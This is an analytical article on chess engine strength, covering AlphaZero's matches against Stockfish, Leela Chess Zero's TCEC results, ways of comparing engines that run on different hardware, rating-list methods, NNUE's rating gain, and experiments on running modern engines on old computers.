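Laskos then tried to imitate the whole match. A copy of Stockfish with 12 seconds a move played the part of AlphaZero against a copy with 3 seconds a move and the small table. The "AlphaZero" copy won 19 games, drew 20 and lost 1, a lead of about 168 Elo points. For a second match, Laskos gave the other copy everything the critics had asked for: an opening book, endgame tablebases, enough memory, and the freedom to divide the same total time among its moves. The "AlphaZero" copy won 3 games, drew 35 and lost 2, a lead of only 9 points.

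With 40 games in each match, those figures are very rough, but the difference between them is too big to be chance. A more serious weakness, which Laskos partly acknowledged, is that the test's opening book, Cerebellum, was designed to beat Stockfish, and the stand-in for AlphaZero was Stockfish. The real AlphaZero might not make the mistakes the book was meant to exploit. So the experiment showed that the conditions mattered, but it couldn't show how much of AlphaZero's lead they explained.

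### The second match

DeepMind had much better evidence by early 2018 but did not publish it until that December. AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, with 3 hours for each side plus 15 seconds a move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero*, Stockfish used the settings from its 2016 TCEC final, with 44 threads on 44 processor cores, a 32 GB hash table and tablebases for all endgames with up to six pieces. Stockfish could now manage its own time. AlphaZero used a cruder method, spending one-twentieth of its remaining time on each move, or nine minutes on the first.

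AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6.

| Match against Stockfish 8 | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Lead in Elo points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, starting position | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64.0% | 100 | 68 to 134 |
| 2017, twelve human openings | 290 | 886 | 24 | 61.1% | 78 | 69 to 88 |
| 2018, starting position | 155 | 839 | 6 | 57.5% | 52 | 44 to 60 |

The ranges assume that the games were independent. Even so, the lead was clearly smaller in the second match than in the first, and Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. The 48-point drop does not isolate the effect of the bad settings, because the games were also far longer, which by itself produces more draws between strong engines, and DeepMind had retrained AlphaZero in the meantime.

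Silver and colleagues added several further matches to meet particular objections, and AlphaZero won the following ones:

- Against a development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, close to the coming Stockfish 9, the results were almost the same as against Stockfish 8, according to Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.
- Against a variant of Stockfish with the Cerebellum book, AlphaZero lost a substantial number of games as Black for the first time.
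- From the opening positions of the 2016 TCEC final, both sides lost more games, because many of those positions favour one side.

In the games with the book, DeepMind made AlphaZero choose its opening moves partly at random to avoid duplicates, which also made it lose some games. Even so, the book didn't close the gap as it had in Laskos's imitation. Lai (2018), one of AlphaZero's programmers, discussed this in *Alphazero news* with a forum member who found it surprising, since the book reliably helped Stockfish against other alpha-beta engines. The forum member concluded that how good a position is depends more than one would think on who has to play it.

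Some accounts combine these tests. The Chess Programming Wiki, for instance, describes the 1,000 games as spread over several versions of Stockfish, but the *Science* article attributes the 155 wins and 6 losses to the match with the 2016 champion alone.

DeepMind also gave AlphaZero less time while Stockfish kept its full 3 hours. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, while searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. Pete reported that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time.

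Cutting AlphaZero's time by a factor of ten, as in this test, is equivalent to halving it 3.3 times. If the program led by 52 points with full time and was still ahead after the cut, each halving reduced its lead by less than 16 points on average. In Laskos's fast games, by contrast, Stockfish gained about 168 points from four times as much time and a better-sized hash table. The engines differ, so the comparison is loose, but a point is evidently much harder to gain in slow games on powerful machines, where most games end in draws. A 52-point lead there is a bigger difference in strength than it would be on a list of fast games.

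chess24, a chess news site, described the new matches as much more rigorous and listed what they had dealt with: the small memory, the odd number of threads and the fixed time per move. The newer version and the book took care of two more complaints. What remained was the hardware, which DeepMind had not tried to make equal, and the fact that DeepMind had organized every game itself. It released 210 of the games, enough for others to judge the quality of play but not to repeat the experiment.

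### Why AlphaZero has no list rating

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so CCRL, CEGT and SSDF could not test and rate it. Its published opponents in chess were all versions of Stockfish, so nobody knows how it would have scored against Komodo or Houdini, or whether it would have beaten weaker engines as often as Stockfish did. Rating lists count such games, which can change the order at the top.

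The 2017 paper charts AlphaZero's rating during training and shows it passing Stockfish's after four hours. But Silver and colleagues calculated those ratings from games at one second a move between successive versions of AlphaZero and a single outside engine, and set the level by Stockfish's published rating. The chart is therefore useful for following the training, but it doesn't replace a place on a rating list. Romstad also considered the "four hours" misleading because of the amount of hardware used. Without a proper rating, people guessed, and the grandmaster Wesley So suggested 3700, or perhaps close to 4000.

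Adding 52 points to Stockfish 8's rating on a rating list would give only a guess at AlphaZero's rating, because the list uses much faster games played on ordinary desktop processors.

Comparing AlphaZero's lead with Stockfish's own progress is more informative, though it has the same problem. Stockfish gained about 84 points on CCRL's list from version 8 to version 10, or 42 points a year. At that pace, AlphaZero's 52 points equal about 15 months of development, and the 100 points of the first match equal a little under two and a half years. But CCRL plays fast games on modest hardware, which widens rating gaps, so the step from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 10 would probably have been worth less than 84 points in DeepMind's conditions. The test against the January 2018 version supports this, because AlphaZero's results hardly changed even though Stockfish had been improved for more than a year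 since version 8. AlphaZero's true lead was therefore probably more than 15 months of progress, but there is no good way to estimate how much more.

By the time the *Science* article appeared, Stockfish 10 was out. Kaufman thought it would probably beat AlphaZero under TCEC conditions, but nobody could test this without a copy of AlphaZero.

### Leela's first year

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led Leela Chess Zero, a public effort to rebuild AlphaZero. The project was announced on a chess programming forum on 9 January 2018, and three months later Leela entered the lowest division of TCEC's twelfth season. It finished last, with two draws and one win in 28 games, and it won that game only because its opponent, Scorpio, crashed after three moves. In August it returned to the same division and finished first, with 14 wins, 12 draws and 2 losses. Its score rose from 7% to 71%, although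 some of the opponents were different.

In Season 14, at the end of 2018, Leela won three divisions in a row to reach the top one. There it drew with Black against Stockfish in the last round, the result it needed to finish ahead of Komodo and qualify for the superfinal. The superfinal is a 100-game title match in which the organizers set the openings and each engine plays both sides of them. Stockfish beat Leela 50.5 to 49.5, with 10 wins, 9 losses and 81 draws.

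By January 2019, Leela had also beaten Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero beat, in a 100-game match. This is the nearest thing to an independent check on DeepMind's result, because volunteers had built Leela by following the published method. They had also used the details of AlphaZero's network and training that came out with the *Science* article in December. But Stockfish had improved by then, and Leela was only just strong enough to play a close match against the current version.

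### Level with the hand-crafted Stockfish

The superfinals provide the best series of direct results between the two engines because they use long games and the strongest available versions. The table's last column converts each score into Elo points.

| Season | Year | Leela | Stockfish | Stockfish's evaluation | Leela's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2018–19 | 49.5 | 50.5 | hand-crafted | −3 |
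| 15 | 2019 | 53.5 | 46.5 | hand-crafted | +24 |
| 17 | 2020 | 52.5 | 47.5 | hand-crafted | +17 |
| 18 | 2020 | 46.5 | 53.5 | hand-crafted | −24 |
| 19 | 2020 | 45.5 | 54.5 | NNUE | −31 |
| 20 | 2020–21 | 47 | 53 | NNUE | −21 |
| 21 | 2021 | 44 | 56 | NNUE | −42 |

A 100-game match with about 80 draws has an error of roughly 30 Elo points either way, so none of the first four results shows on its own which engine was stronger. Across all four, Leela scored 202 points and Stockfish 198, a lead of 3 or 4 Elo points with an error of about 15. Both engines changed between seasons, but over the whole period it is hard to say which was stronger.

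Stockfish regained the title from Leela in Season 18 with its hand-crafted evaluation, and it has won every superfinal since. It first played a superfinal with an NNUE network in Season 19.

Leela missed the superfinal of Season 16 even though it was the only engine in the top division that did not lose a game, and it won one of its six games against Stockfish. It finished third, half a point behind AllieStein, an engine derived partly from Leela. Leela won only nine games in all, while Stockfish and AllieStein won 14 each. Because Leela was not very good at beating weaker engines, a table based on results against the whole field could place it lower than its matches with Stockfish would. Stockfish, also unbeaten, had missed the superfinal in Season 10 because it did not beat weaker engines often enough.

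Results in other tournaments from this period were similar, though slightly more in Leela's favour. In April 2019 Leela became the first neural-network engine to win Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship, a series of faster events. It then won four of the main events in a row, from the eleventh in 2019 to the fourteenth in 2020, and Stockfish came fourth in that last event.

CEGT's lists also had the two engines close shortly before NNUE arrived. In the update of 21 June 2020, Schüle (2020), in *CEGT*, reported ratings at 40 moves in 20 minutes of 3514 for Leela after 499 games and 3515 for Stockfish 11 on eight threads after 900. Leela's rating applies only to version 0.25.1 with the LS15 network. Volunteers often produced new networks for Leela, and a new one could matter as much as a new version of an ordinary engine. On CEGT's faster list, at 40 moves in 4 minutes, LS14 had been rated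 53 points above LS13.

CEGT had just opened another list, with 25 minutes a game plus 8 seconds a move and only one processor core for conventional engines. Leela led it with 3506, followed by Stockfish 11 with 3448. The 58-point lead is uncertain, because Leela had played only 200 games there and its rating had an error of 44 points either way. The averages in the table imply that Leela beat Stockfish 11 58–42 over 100 games and Stoofvlees II, another neural-network engine, 65–35 over the other 100, so its rating reflects little more than two match results. The two engines were level on the older list, and the main difference is that Stockfish had eight cores there instead of one.

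Volunteers generally tested Leela less often than other engines because its games had to run one at a time. A CEGT tester explained in the same thread that an ordinary computer could run five games between conventional engines at once and finish 100 in about 27 hours. With fewer games, Leela's list ratings are less precise and harder to follow from year to year than Stockfish's.

### After NNUE

Stockfish won its first three superfinals with a neural network, beating Leela 54.5–45.5, 53–47 and 56–44. Over those 300 games it was about 31 Elo points stronger than Leela, with an error of about 20. The two had been about level before, so Stockfish gained some 35 points on Leela, which was also improving.

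The later finals varied more. Leela finished third in Season 22 and missed the final. Stockfish beat it 58.5–41.5 in Season 23, 52–48 in Season 25 (where Leela won 23 games), 57–43 in Season 26 and 58.5–41.5 in Season 27. These scores are not a consistent measure across seasons, because the number of draws fell from 81 in Season 14 to 47 in Season 27. The likely cause is less balanced openings, which widen rating gaps.

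Leela still sometimes won shorter events. It beat Stockfish 8.5–7.5 in the final of the 2023 TCEC Cup, and in 2024 it finished ahead of Stockfish in two TCEC tournaments with many engines and few rounds.

Unlike the other rating lists, SSDF had Leela in first place, with 3591 in 2022 and 3610 in 2023. Stockfish beat Leela in every superfinal they played in those years. Leela's SSDF rating rests on relatively few games, and its tester ran it on a separate machine. The rating is weaker evidence that Leela was stronger than the Stockfish of the time than several hundred games between the two would be. The 19-point rise may not mean much either, since a new version, a new network or the results of other engines could each account for it.

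Leela has also done consistently better with more time. In the Computer Chess Championship, five rounds of events from 2023 to 2025 each had a rapid, a blitz and a very fast "bullet" section. Leela finished second in all five rapid sections but between third and fifth in bullet. Silver and colleagues similarly reported in 2017 that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time. Rating lists based on fast games will therefore tend to show Leela further behind than those based on slow games.

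By late 2026 Leela was no longer the clear second-best engine. It finished third in TCEC's Season 29, again missing the superfinal, and Stockfish won for the twelfth season in a row. In the latest round of the Computer Chess Championship, Leela came fifth in both blitz and rapid and ninth in bullet. Lack of training doesn't explain these results, since by June 2025 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, over 50 times as many as AlphaZero. In November 2026 Stockfish was rated about 3650 on CCRL's 40/15 list, the highest of any engine that runs on an ordinary processor.

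## How can engines that need different hardware be compared?

Two versions of Stockfish can play on the same processor with the same amount of time, so any difference in their results comes from the programs. Stockfish can't be compared with AlphaZero or Leela this way, because they are built for different hardware. Silver and colleagues note that Stockfish can't use a graphics card or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips for running neural networks. They designed AlphaZero for that kind of chip. On a computer with both an ordinary processor and a chip for neural networks, Stockfish leaves the 2nd chip idle, although it is the most expensive part.

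Running both engines on processors alone would treat them equally, but it would mostly show how badly a large network runs on the wrong chip. For bullet games, *Chess.com Computer Ratings* (2020) gives Leela 3664.5 points in its normal form and 3402.8 on processors only, although the lower figure comes from just 33 games. The processor-only blitz rating is more reliable because it comes from 1,100 games. It was 3582, which is 177 points below Stockfish with its hand-crafted evaluation. With graphics cards, Leela had been about level with that kind of Stockfish in long matches.

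### One match, several yardsticks

DeepMind's 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8 is a good example because both engines' hardware is known. Each engine had 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero also had four first-generation TPUs.

The easiest measure is nodes per second, the number of positions an engine examines each second, but it doesn't account for how much computation each position takes. Stockfish examined 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero 60,000, a thousandfold difference, but AlphaZero's network needed far more computation per position than Stockfish's hand-crafted evaluation.

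AlphaZero had the hardware advantage if capacity is measured in arithmetic operations. One participant in the forum thread *Historic Milestone* equated a single TPU with 30 processors of 18 cores each, which would make four TPUs equal to 2,160 cores, or 49 times what Stockfish had. The estimate is rough and covers only the arithmetic that neural networks need. A TPU multiplies large tables of numbers very fast, but that doesn't help generate moves or choose which line to examine next, so Stockfish could not have used the extra capacity.

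Price is hard to work out because Google did not sell TPUs. DeepMind said a TPU runs a network at a speed roughly similar to that of Nvidia's Titan V graphics card. In *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, the chess journalist Albert Silver (2018), who is not the DeepMind researcher of that surname, likened the Titan V to a card that cost $1,200, or $4,800 for four. He also identified Stockfish's hardware as two 22-core Xeon processors running at 2.2 GHz. Intel's E5-2699 v4 fits that description and has a recommended price of $4,115, so a pair costs $8,230.

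On those figures, Stockfish's processors cost more than the equivalent of AlphaZero's special chips. But AlphaZero also had 44 cores. If they cost the same as Stockfish's and AlphaZero needed all of them, its hardware cost $13,030 in total, or 1.6 times as much as Stockfish's. In *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"*, corres (2019) asked a chess programming forum how to compare such systems. To avoid this problem, one contributor suggested comparing whole computers, one with a cheap processor and an expensive graphics card and the other with the reverse. The same contributor admitted that prices depend on when and where one buys.

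Intel rates 22-core, 2.2 GHz processors of that family at 135 or 145 watts, depending on the model, so Stockfish's two processors were rated at 270 to 290 watts in total. AlphaZero's machine had four TPUs in addition to its own 44 cores, so it is very unlikely to have used less power at full load.

The engines can also be compared on hardware that a chess player is likely to own. In 2018 a player was unlikely to own either machine, and hardware varies from player to player. A participant in corres's thread went further and argued that the only true ratio between the engines is the one you get on your own computer.

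| Yardstick | Stockfish 8 | AlphaZero | AlphaZero's amount relative to Stockfish's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes per second | 60 million | 60,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Network arithmetic, in processor cores | 44 | about 2,160 | 49 times |
| Price, counting only AlphaZero's special chips | $8,230 | $4,800 | 0.6 times |
| Price, counting its 44 cores too | $8,230 | $13,030 | 1.6 times |
| Rated power | 270–290 W | a similar amount plus four TPUs | more |

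The winner can depend on which measure is used to equalize the hardware. In DeepMind's matches with unequal time, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time and fell behind with a thirtieth. Taking away time should have about the same effect as taking away chips. AlphaZero would still win if it gave up a little over a third of its time to offset the higher price of its hardware. Stockfish would win if arithmetic were equalized, because AlphaZero could keep only a forty-ninth of its time. Equalizing nodes per second would instead require giving AlphaZero a thousand times as much time as it had.

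The price of a whole computer seems the least bad of these measures for judging which engine is more useful. Comparing arithmetic capacity reveals more about how efficiently each program computes, but it counts against AlphaZero a kind of capacity that its opponent could not have used.

### The Leela ratio

Leela's testers wanted a number they could work out at home. As the engine improved, people began posting results in which Leela, on a strong graphics card, crushed a Stockfish that had a single processor core. Dietrich Kappe, a programmer who trained networks for such engines, proposed measuring any pair of machines against DeepMind's first match:

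Leela ratio = 875 × (Leela's nodes per second) / (Stockfish's nodes per second)

The factor of 875 is the ratio of the speeds in the 2017 paper, where Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000. A ratio of 1 therefore means that the two engines' speeds are in the same proportion as in that match. A ratio above 1 means that the hardware favours Leela more than DeepMind's hardware favoured AlphaZero.

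Kappe's script *leela ratio* comes with an example. On a GTX 1070 graphics card Leela examined 5,363 positions a second, and on four processor threads Stockfish examined 5,737,993:

875 × 5,363 / 5,737,993 = 0.818

Relative to Stockfish, this Leela searched about 18% fewer positions than AlphaZero had. With the speeds in DeepMind's 2018 paper, the factor would have been 1,000 instead of 875, and the same computer would have scored 0.935.

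Kappe (2019), in *How to find your Leela Ratio*, defended the number as "semi-arbitrary" but good at predicting results. But a small network runs faster than a large one, so switching networks changes the ratio even on the same hardware. Kappe's script therefore recommends an old network and an old Stockfish as fixed references. Graphics cards also need time to reach full speed. *How to find your Leela Ratio* includes a report from a GTX 1070 owner whose card took about two seconds to approach full speed, and who had seen match results reverse completely in very fast games.

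Speeds also vary during a game. Hugo (2019), in *my Lc0 spreadsheet*, measured about 18 million positions a second for Stockfish on 12 cores and 24,000 to 25,000 for Leela. That works out at 1.17 to 1.22 in the starting position, but he put the average over whole games at about 1.1. Kai Laskos doubted even the 1.1 figure, because DeepMind's later paper gave average speeds during play, not benchmark speeds.

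One position searched by Leela or AlphaZero is not equivalent to a fixed number searched by Stockfish. In *Leela vs Stockfish* (Mike, 2019), Leela examined one position per move, which means it played its network's first choice without searching. It scored 48.5 out of 53 against Stockfish 10 limited to 750 positions per move, a lead of over 400 Elo points. AlphaZero led Stockfish by 52 Elo points in a match with a similar ratio, 1 to 1,000, where both engines searched for minutes. Stockfish misses simple tactics when limited to 750 positions but finds them with a slightly larger search, so the first few thousand positions help it far more than later ones.

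Stockfish's switch to NNUE made the ratio even harder to interpret, because nodes per second can be misleading even between two versions of one engine. Larry Kaufman, one of Komodo's developers, reported in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) that version 12 ran at about 76% of version 11's speed on his machine. If Stockfish slowed by the same proportion on Kappe's computer, the ratio there would rise from 0.82 to 1.08, although the hardware was the same and Stockfish had become stronger. Kaufman also found that version 12 searched 0.23 half-moves deeper on average, despite examining fewer positions.

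By December 2019 Kappe himself called the ratio "naive and outdated" in corres's thread, though he still saw a need for some such measure. Pohl instead adjusts the thinking time. In *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing*, he compared speeds on his notebook with those in the TCEC tournament and decided that his processor was much too fast for his RTX 3060 graphics card, so he gives Stockfish 1 minute plus 1 second a move and Leela twice that. Leela's best network finished 11 points behind Stockfish 15.1, with an error of 14. This near tie applies to TCEC's balance of hardware, which Pohl set out to imitate. With equal time on the same notebook, Leela would presumably be further behind.

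### What the rating lists do

CCRL uses a Stockfish 10 benchmark to scale thinking time to an Intel i7-4770K, which works well for engines that run on a CPU. Both *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (11th January 2020)* (2020) and Banks's update of September 2026 specify the same processor and benchmark, so CCRL did not change its hardware standard when Stockfish changed its evaluation. In the thread with Kappe, Laskos put the benchmark's variation across time controls and memory settings at under 10%.

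Stockfish 10 doesn't use the graphics card, so the benchmark can't measure the card's speed. If two testers had the same card but one had a processor twice as fast, the rule would make the one with the faster processor give Leela half as long to think, even though the card was no faster. CCRL deals with this by printing the card in the engine's name. The September 2026 table for shuffled starting positions has an entry for "Lc0 0.32.1 RTX 5050 BT4-it332", and the rating applies to that combination of Leela version, graphics card and network.

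A different graphics card can change Leela's rating a lot. The web page *How strong is Stockfish 11 ?*, last updated in June 2020, has results for Leela on a GTX 1060, a much weaker card than the RTX 2080 that CCRL used for its fast list. Leela played 500 games against Stockfish 11 running on one thread and 500 against it running on four.

| Opponent | Opponent's CCRL rating | Opponent's score | Leela's implied rating on a GTX 1060 | Leela's CCRL rating on an RTX 2080 |
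|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11, one thread | 3534 | 53.9% | 3507 | 3641 |
| Stockfish 11, four threads | 3596 | 67.9% | 3466 | 3641 |

Leela played 134 to 175 points below its list rating. Other factors, such as a different network or the choice of a single opponent, may have contributed, but the drop is large enough to reverse the order of the two engines. CCRL rated Leela 45 points ahead of Stockfish running on four threads. On a GTX 1060, Leela would have been about 130 points behind. The number of processor cores also matters. On the CEGT lists, Leela led Stockfish 11 running on one core but only equalled it running on eight.

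SSDF avoids scaling by tying each rating to a particular computer. In its May 2022 list (SSDF, 2022), Leela ran on an RTX 3060 Ti, while most modern engines ran on the AMD 1800X, an eight-core processor released more than three years before that card. There is no basis for treating the two as equivalent. Leela's 14-point lead over Stockfish 13 on that list is well within the margin of error, and a newer processor for Stockfish could easily have put Leela behind.

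SSDF has also rated five engines on both the 1800X and its older machine, the quad-core Intel Q6600, so its list shows directly how much the change of hardware affects an engine's rating.

| Engine | Rating on the AMD 1800X | Rating on the Intel Q6600 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | 3476 | 3439 | 37 |
| Booot 6.5 | 3426 | 3359 | 67 |
| Pedone 3.1 | 3423 | 3359 | 64 |
| Chiron 5.01 | 3356 | 3330 | 26 |
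| Marvin 5.1.0 | 3321 | 3218 | 103 |

The average gain is 59 points. The 1800X has twice as many cores as the Q6600 and runs them at 3.6 GHz instead of 2.4, which makes it three times as fast before counting any improvement in the cores themselves. An engine that used all the cores would have gained at most about 37 points for each doubling of speed, and Stockfish 9 at most about 23. Extra speed helps less in slow games like these.

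These figures are imprecise. Stockfish's difference of 37 points has an error of about 40, and the average has an error of about 25. Engines on the older machine also rarely play engines on the newer one. For example, all seven opponents that SSDF lists for Chiron on the Q6600 also ran on a Q6600, while on the newer machine Chiron played only Leela and engines on the 1800X. Games between engines on the same machine don't measure the difference between machines, so the estimated size of the step depends on other games that connect the two groups.

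### NNUE and the processor

Stockfish 12's neural network, NNUE, doesn't need a graphics card, so Stockfish 12 and Stockfish 11 can play on the same processor. This makes their ratings much easier to compare than Leela's and Stockfish's, but the size of the gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 still depends on the processor.

The network runs fast because it uses vector instructions such as AVX2. The Q6600, which came out years before AVX2, can run the network with older and narrower instructions, but each evaluation takes longer. A hand-crafted evaluation would slow down much less. Stockfish should therefore gain less from NNUE on an old processor than on a new one.

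According to Banks, CCRL's testers use AVX2 builds of each engine where they exist. That keeps their machines reasonably alike. But their benchmark is an engine with a hand-crafted evaluation. Two processors can run Stockfish 10 equally fast and still differ on Stockfish 12 because one has better vector instructions.

Published figures differ on how much the first networks slowed Stockfish. With NNUE, it kept about half its speed according to cp4space, 61% on Klein's inexpensive desktop, and 76% according to Kaufman. Some of this variation must come from the choice of positions and from the hybrid rule, under which Stockfish 12 sometimes skipped the network. These figures alone aren't enough to determine how much is due to the processors.

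### How much speed is a rating gain worth?

A gain in rating points can also be expressed as the extra speed an old engine would need to match a new one. This has some appeal because it equates a software improvement with faster hardware, which a user could buy.

When a forum member asked how much more processing power Stockfish 11 would need to equal Stockfish 12, Kaufman guessed "between 3x and 4x the speed" and said he might measure it some day. He had just found version 12 to be 116 points stronger at 2 minutes plus 1 second a move, on one thread. Since 3x to 4x is 1.6 to 2 doublings, his guess implies 58 to 73 points per doubling.

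Laskos's experiments with Stockfish's memory roughly support him. A copy with four times as much time and a better-sized hash table led by about 168 points, and the hash table alone was worth 43. That leaves about 125 points for the fourfold increase in time, so a gain of 116 points would take a little under four times the speed.

Other evidence points to a smaller multiple. *How strong is Stockfish 11 ?* reports matches in which various engines first played 1,000 games against Stockfish 11 with equal time, then 800 with twice Stockfish's time, and so on until their scores were even.

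| Engine | Score on equal time | Deficit in Elo points | Time it needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 14 | 29.9% | 148 | 2 to 2.5 times Stockfish's |
| Houdini 6.03 | 26.4% | 178 | 3 to 3.5 times |
| Xiphos 0.6 | 16.1% | 287 | 7 to 8 times |
| Ethereal 12 | 14.6% | 307 | 5 to 6 times |

Doubling Komodo's time raised its score from 29.9% to 45.5%, a gain of 117 points. That is more than Stockfish 11's deficit, and it took less extra time than Kaufman guessed. If Stockfish 11 had gained as much, doubling its speed would have been just enough. But Komodo is a different program, and the answer also depends on how fast the games are. For fast games, two to four times the speed is a fair summary.

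In slow games, doubling an engine's speed adds fewer rating points, but NNUE may also add fewer, since more games end in draws. The speed equivalent could therefore stay steadier than the rating gain. Dividing a rating gain from one list by the value of a doubling from another does not give the speed equivalent.

In a 2021 post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke made a comparison over a longer period. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. That is five doublings. If Kaufman was right about version 12, that version alone accounts for 1.6 to 2 of them.

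Hippke also asked how much of the progress came from hardware. A good home processor in 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one in 2013. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computing. It trailed Stockfish 13 by 379 points on CCRL's lists and by 631 in the Stockfish developers' tests, in which new versions play old ones. Hippke used these figures to attribute 30% to 50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to software.

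That overstates hardware's share. CCRL's 379 points already compare the two versions on the same hardware, so the 189 points from hardware must be added to them. Hardware then supplied a third of the 568-point total, or 23% using the developers' figure. Counting in doublings avoids the dispute over which rating gap is right, and gives hardware three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

### New engines on old computers

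Slowing a modern engine down shows how much of its strength it would keep on older computers. Hippke (2020) did this with Stockfish 8 in *Measuring hardware overhang*. He uses "hardware overhang" to mean that computers are already fast enough for some achievement but the software is not yet good enough. The wider interest was in artificial intelligence, where a better program might suddenly get more out of existing computers.

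Hippke played 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and a series of older engines. He limited the number of positions each copy could search, to simulate a slower computer, and kept memory the same. He then used old benchmarks to match each speed to the year when such a computer was available. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level, which Hippke took as a rating of 2850, on an Intel 486 from 1994. IBM had needed its supercomputer Deep Blue to beat Kasparov in 1997.

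A year later Hippke redid the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. This time he took as his baseline a CCRL rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on an old Athlon processor. The engine examined about 777,000 positions a second there and had 22.5 seconds a move, or about 17.5 million positions. Hippke halved that number again and again, and had each slowed copy play the one just above it. The twelve steps fall into three groups:

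| Positions per move | Fall in rating over four halvings | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 97 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 403 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 899 | 225 |

The common rule of 70 points per doubling fits only the middle of this range. The loss is about a third of that at the fast end and three times that at the slow end. The individual steps are noisy, and Hippke played only about 100 games for some of them, too few to measure a loss of 14 or 20 points. But the trend across the three groups is far too big to be chance. The point where a doubling becomes worth less than 70 points depends on the engine. It was about 1 million positions a move for Stockfish 8, but in a similar experiment Houdini 3 reached it only beyond 4 million.

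This time Hippke also measured speeds with Stockfish itself instead of general processor benchmarks. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997, while the best home programs of the day got there around 2006. That makes the overhang about ten years, compared with the roughly 15 implied by his earlier version.

Even the ten-year estimate is uncertain. Hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years before 2000. He also treats a CCRL rating of 2850 as equal to a human rating of 2850, although the two scales have no reliable connection. Matches between copies of one engine tend to exaggerate rating differences, as his comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 shows, so the slow copies may have been stronger than the table implies.

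Leela did less well on slow machines. In Hippke's first study, it reached about 3000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 reached the same level with half as much computing. The experiment can't show how NNUE would have done, because limiting an engine to fewer positions imitates an old computer only if the old computer slows every engine by the same factor. A processor without modern vector instructions would slow NNUE more than a hand-crafted evaluation.

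Hippke's second round of work responded to *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a better experiment. Christiano wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, faster computers, and software that is better only because it suits faster computers. An engine tuned to search millions of positions per move might have no advantage over an old one when it can search only a few thousand.

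He therefore proposed two tests. The first measures how little computing the new engine needs to win on the old engine's hardware. The second measures how much extra computing the old engine needs to keep up on the new engine's hardware. For example, the new engine might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to keep up. Software progress would then look a hundred times larger in the second test, and the difference would come from adaptation to fast computers.

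The second test was hard to run. When Hippke matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 14, Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games. A score of zero shows that one engine is much weaker but not how much weaker, and he estimated that getting even a few draws could take days of computing. He used Stockfish 3 instead, which is close enough in strength to its successors to score some points against them but limits the comparison to eight years.

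### The computing behind the network

All these measures count only what an engine uses while it plays. AlphaZero also spent nine hours generating training games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, which is another 45,000 chip-hours. Its match machine, with four of the same chips, would have needed about 15 months to generate those games. Silver and colleagues used additional chips to adjust the network's weights, 64 according to the 2017 paper and 16 according to the final one.

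None of the rating lists records how much computing went into training an engine. That makes sense for a list that advises people which engine to use, because players download networks that are already trained. The omission matters more for measuring how much programmers' methods have improved. Christiano wanted to exclude anything an engine had learned with more computing than people could have afforded in the older engine's day, or at least to measure its effect. This covered opening books and endgame tables as well as learned evaluations. Applied strictly to a 1990s computer, that rule would exclude AlphaZero, Leela and every version of NNUE.

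One participant in the discussion thought this undermined the whole comparison. Modern networks can beat old engines even on weak machines. The participant gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that, on a single processor core and with almost no search, plays at a level old Go programs could not reach on large clusters. But nobody could have trained such a network on old hardware, so the participant thought the experiment would mostly measure the value of training. Christiano replied that he still expected progress in one kind of software to be somewhat informative about progress in another.

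Hand-crafted engines also relied on computing that no rating list counted. Stockfish's developers tuned its old evaluation with huge numbers of test games on volunteers' computers. With NNUE, the computing needed to prepare an engine grew and became harder to trace. For Stockfish, it has included Leela's training since version 14, because Stockfish's networks learn from Leela's evaluations. Stockfish needs no graphics card to play, but much of its recent strength depends on computing that other people did on graphics cards.

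## How many rating points did Stockfish gain from NNUE?

In games of about two minutes a side, Stockfish 12 was roughly 110 to 120 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. On CCRL's slower 40/15 list, the gap was about 40 points. Only part of the gain came from the network, because the developers had also spent more than seven months improving the rest of the engine. In fast tests, the network accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, or somewhat more if you count later changes that it made possible.

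### Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11

The best-known figure is about 130 points, which Doggers reported for Chess.com in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. It came from the Stockfish developers' progression tests, which compare the current development version with the last release. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, each August 2020 test had 40,000 games, played at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move on one processor core or 30 seconds plus 0.3 seconds a move on eight. With that many games, the error is only about 2 points.

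Doggers adds that Chess.com's own engine games had confirmed the gain, since Leela and Stockfish with NNUE performed about equally well in them. This is weak confirmation, because Stockfish had already been about level with Leela in the TCEC superfinals before it had a network. A close result against Leela therefore can't show how far Stockfish 12 was ahead of Stockfish 11.

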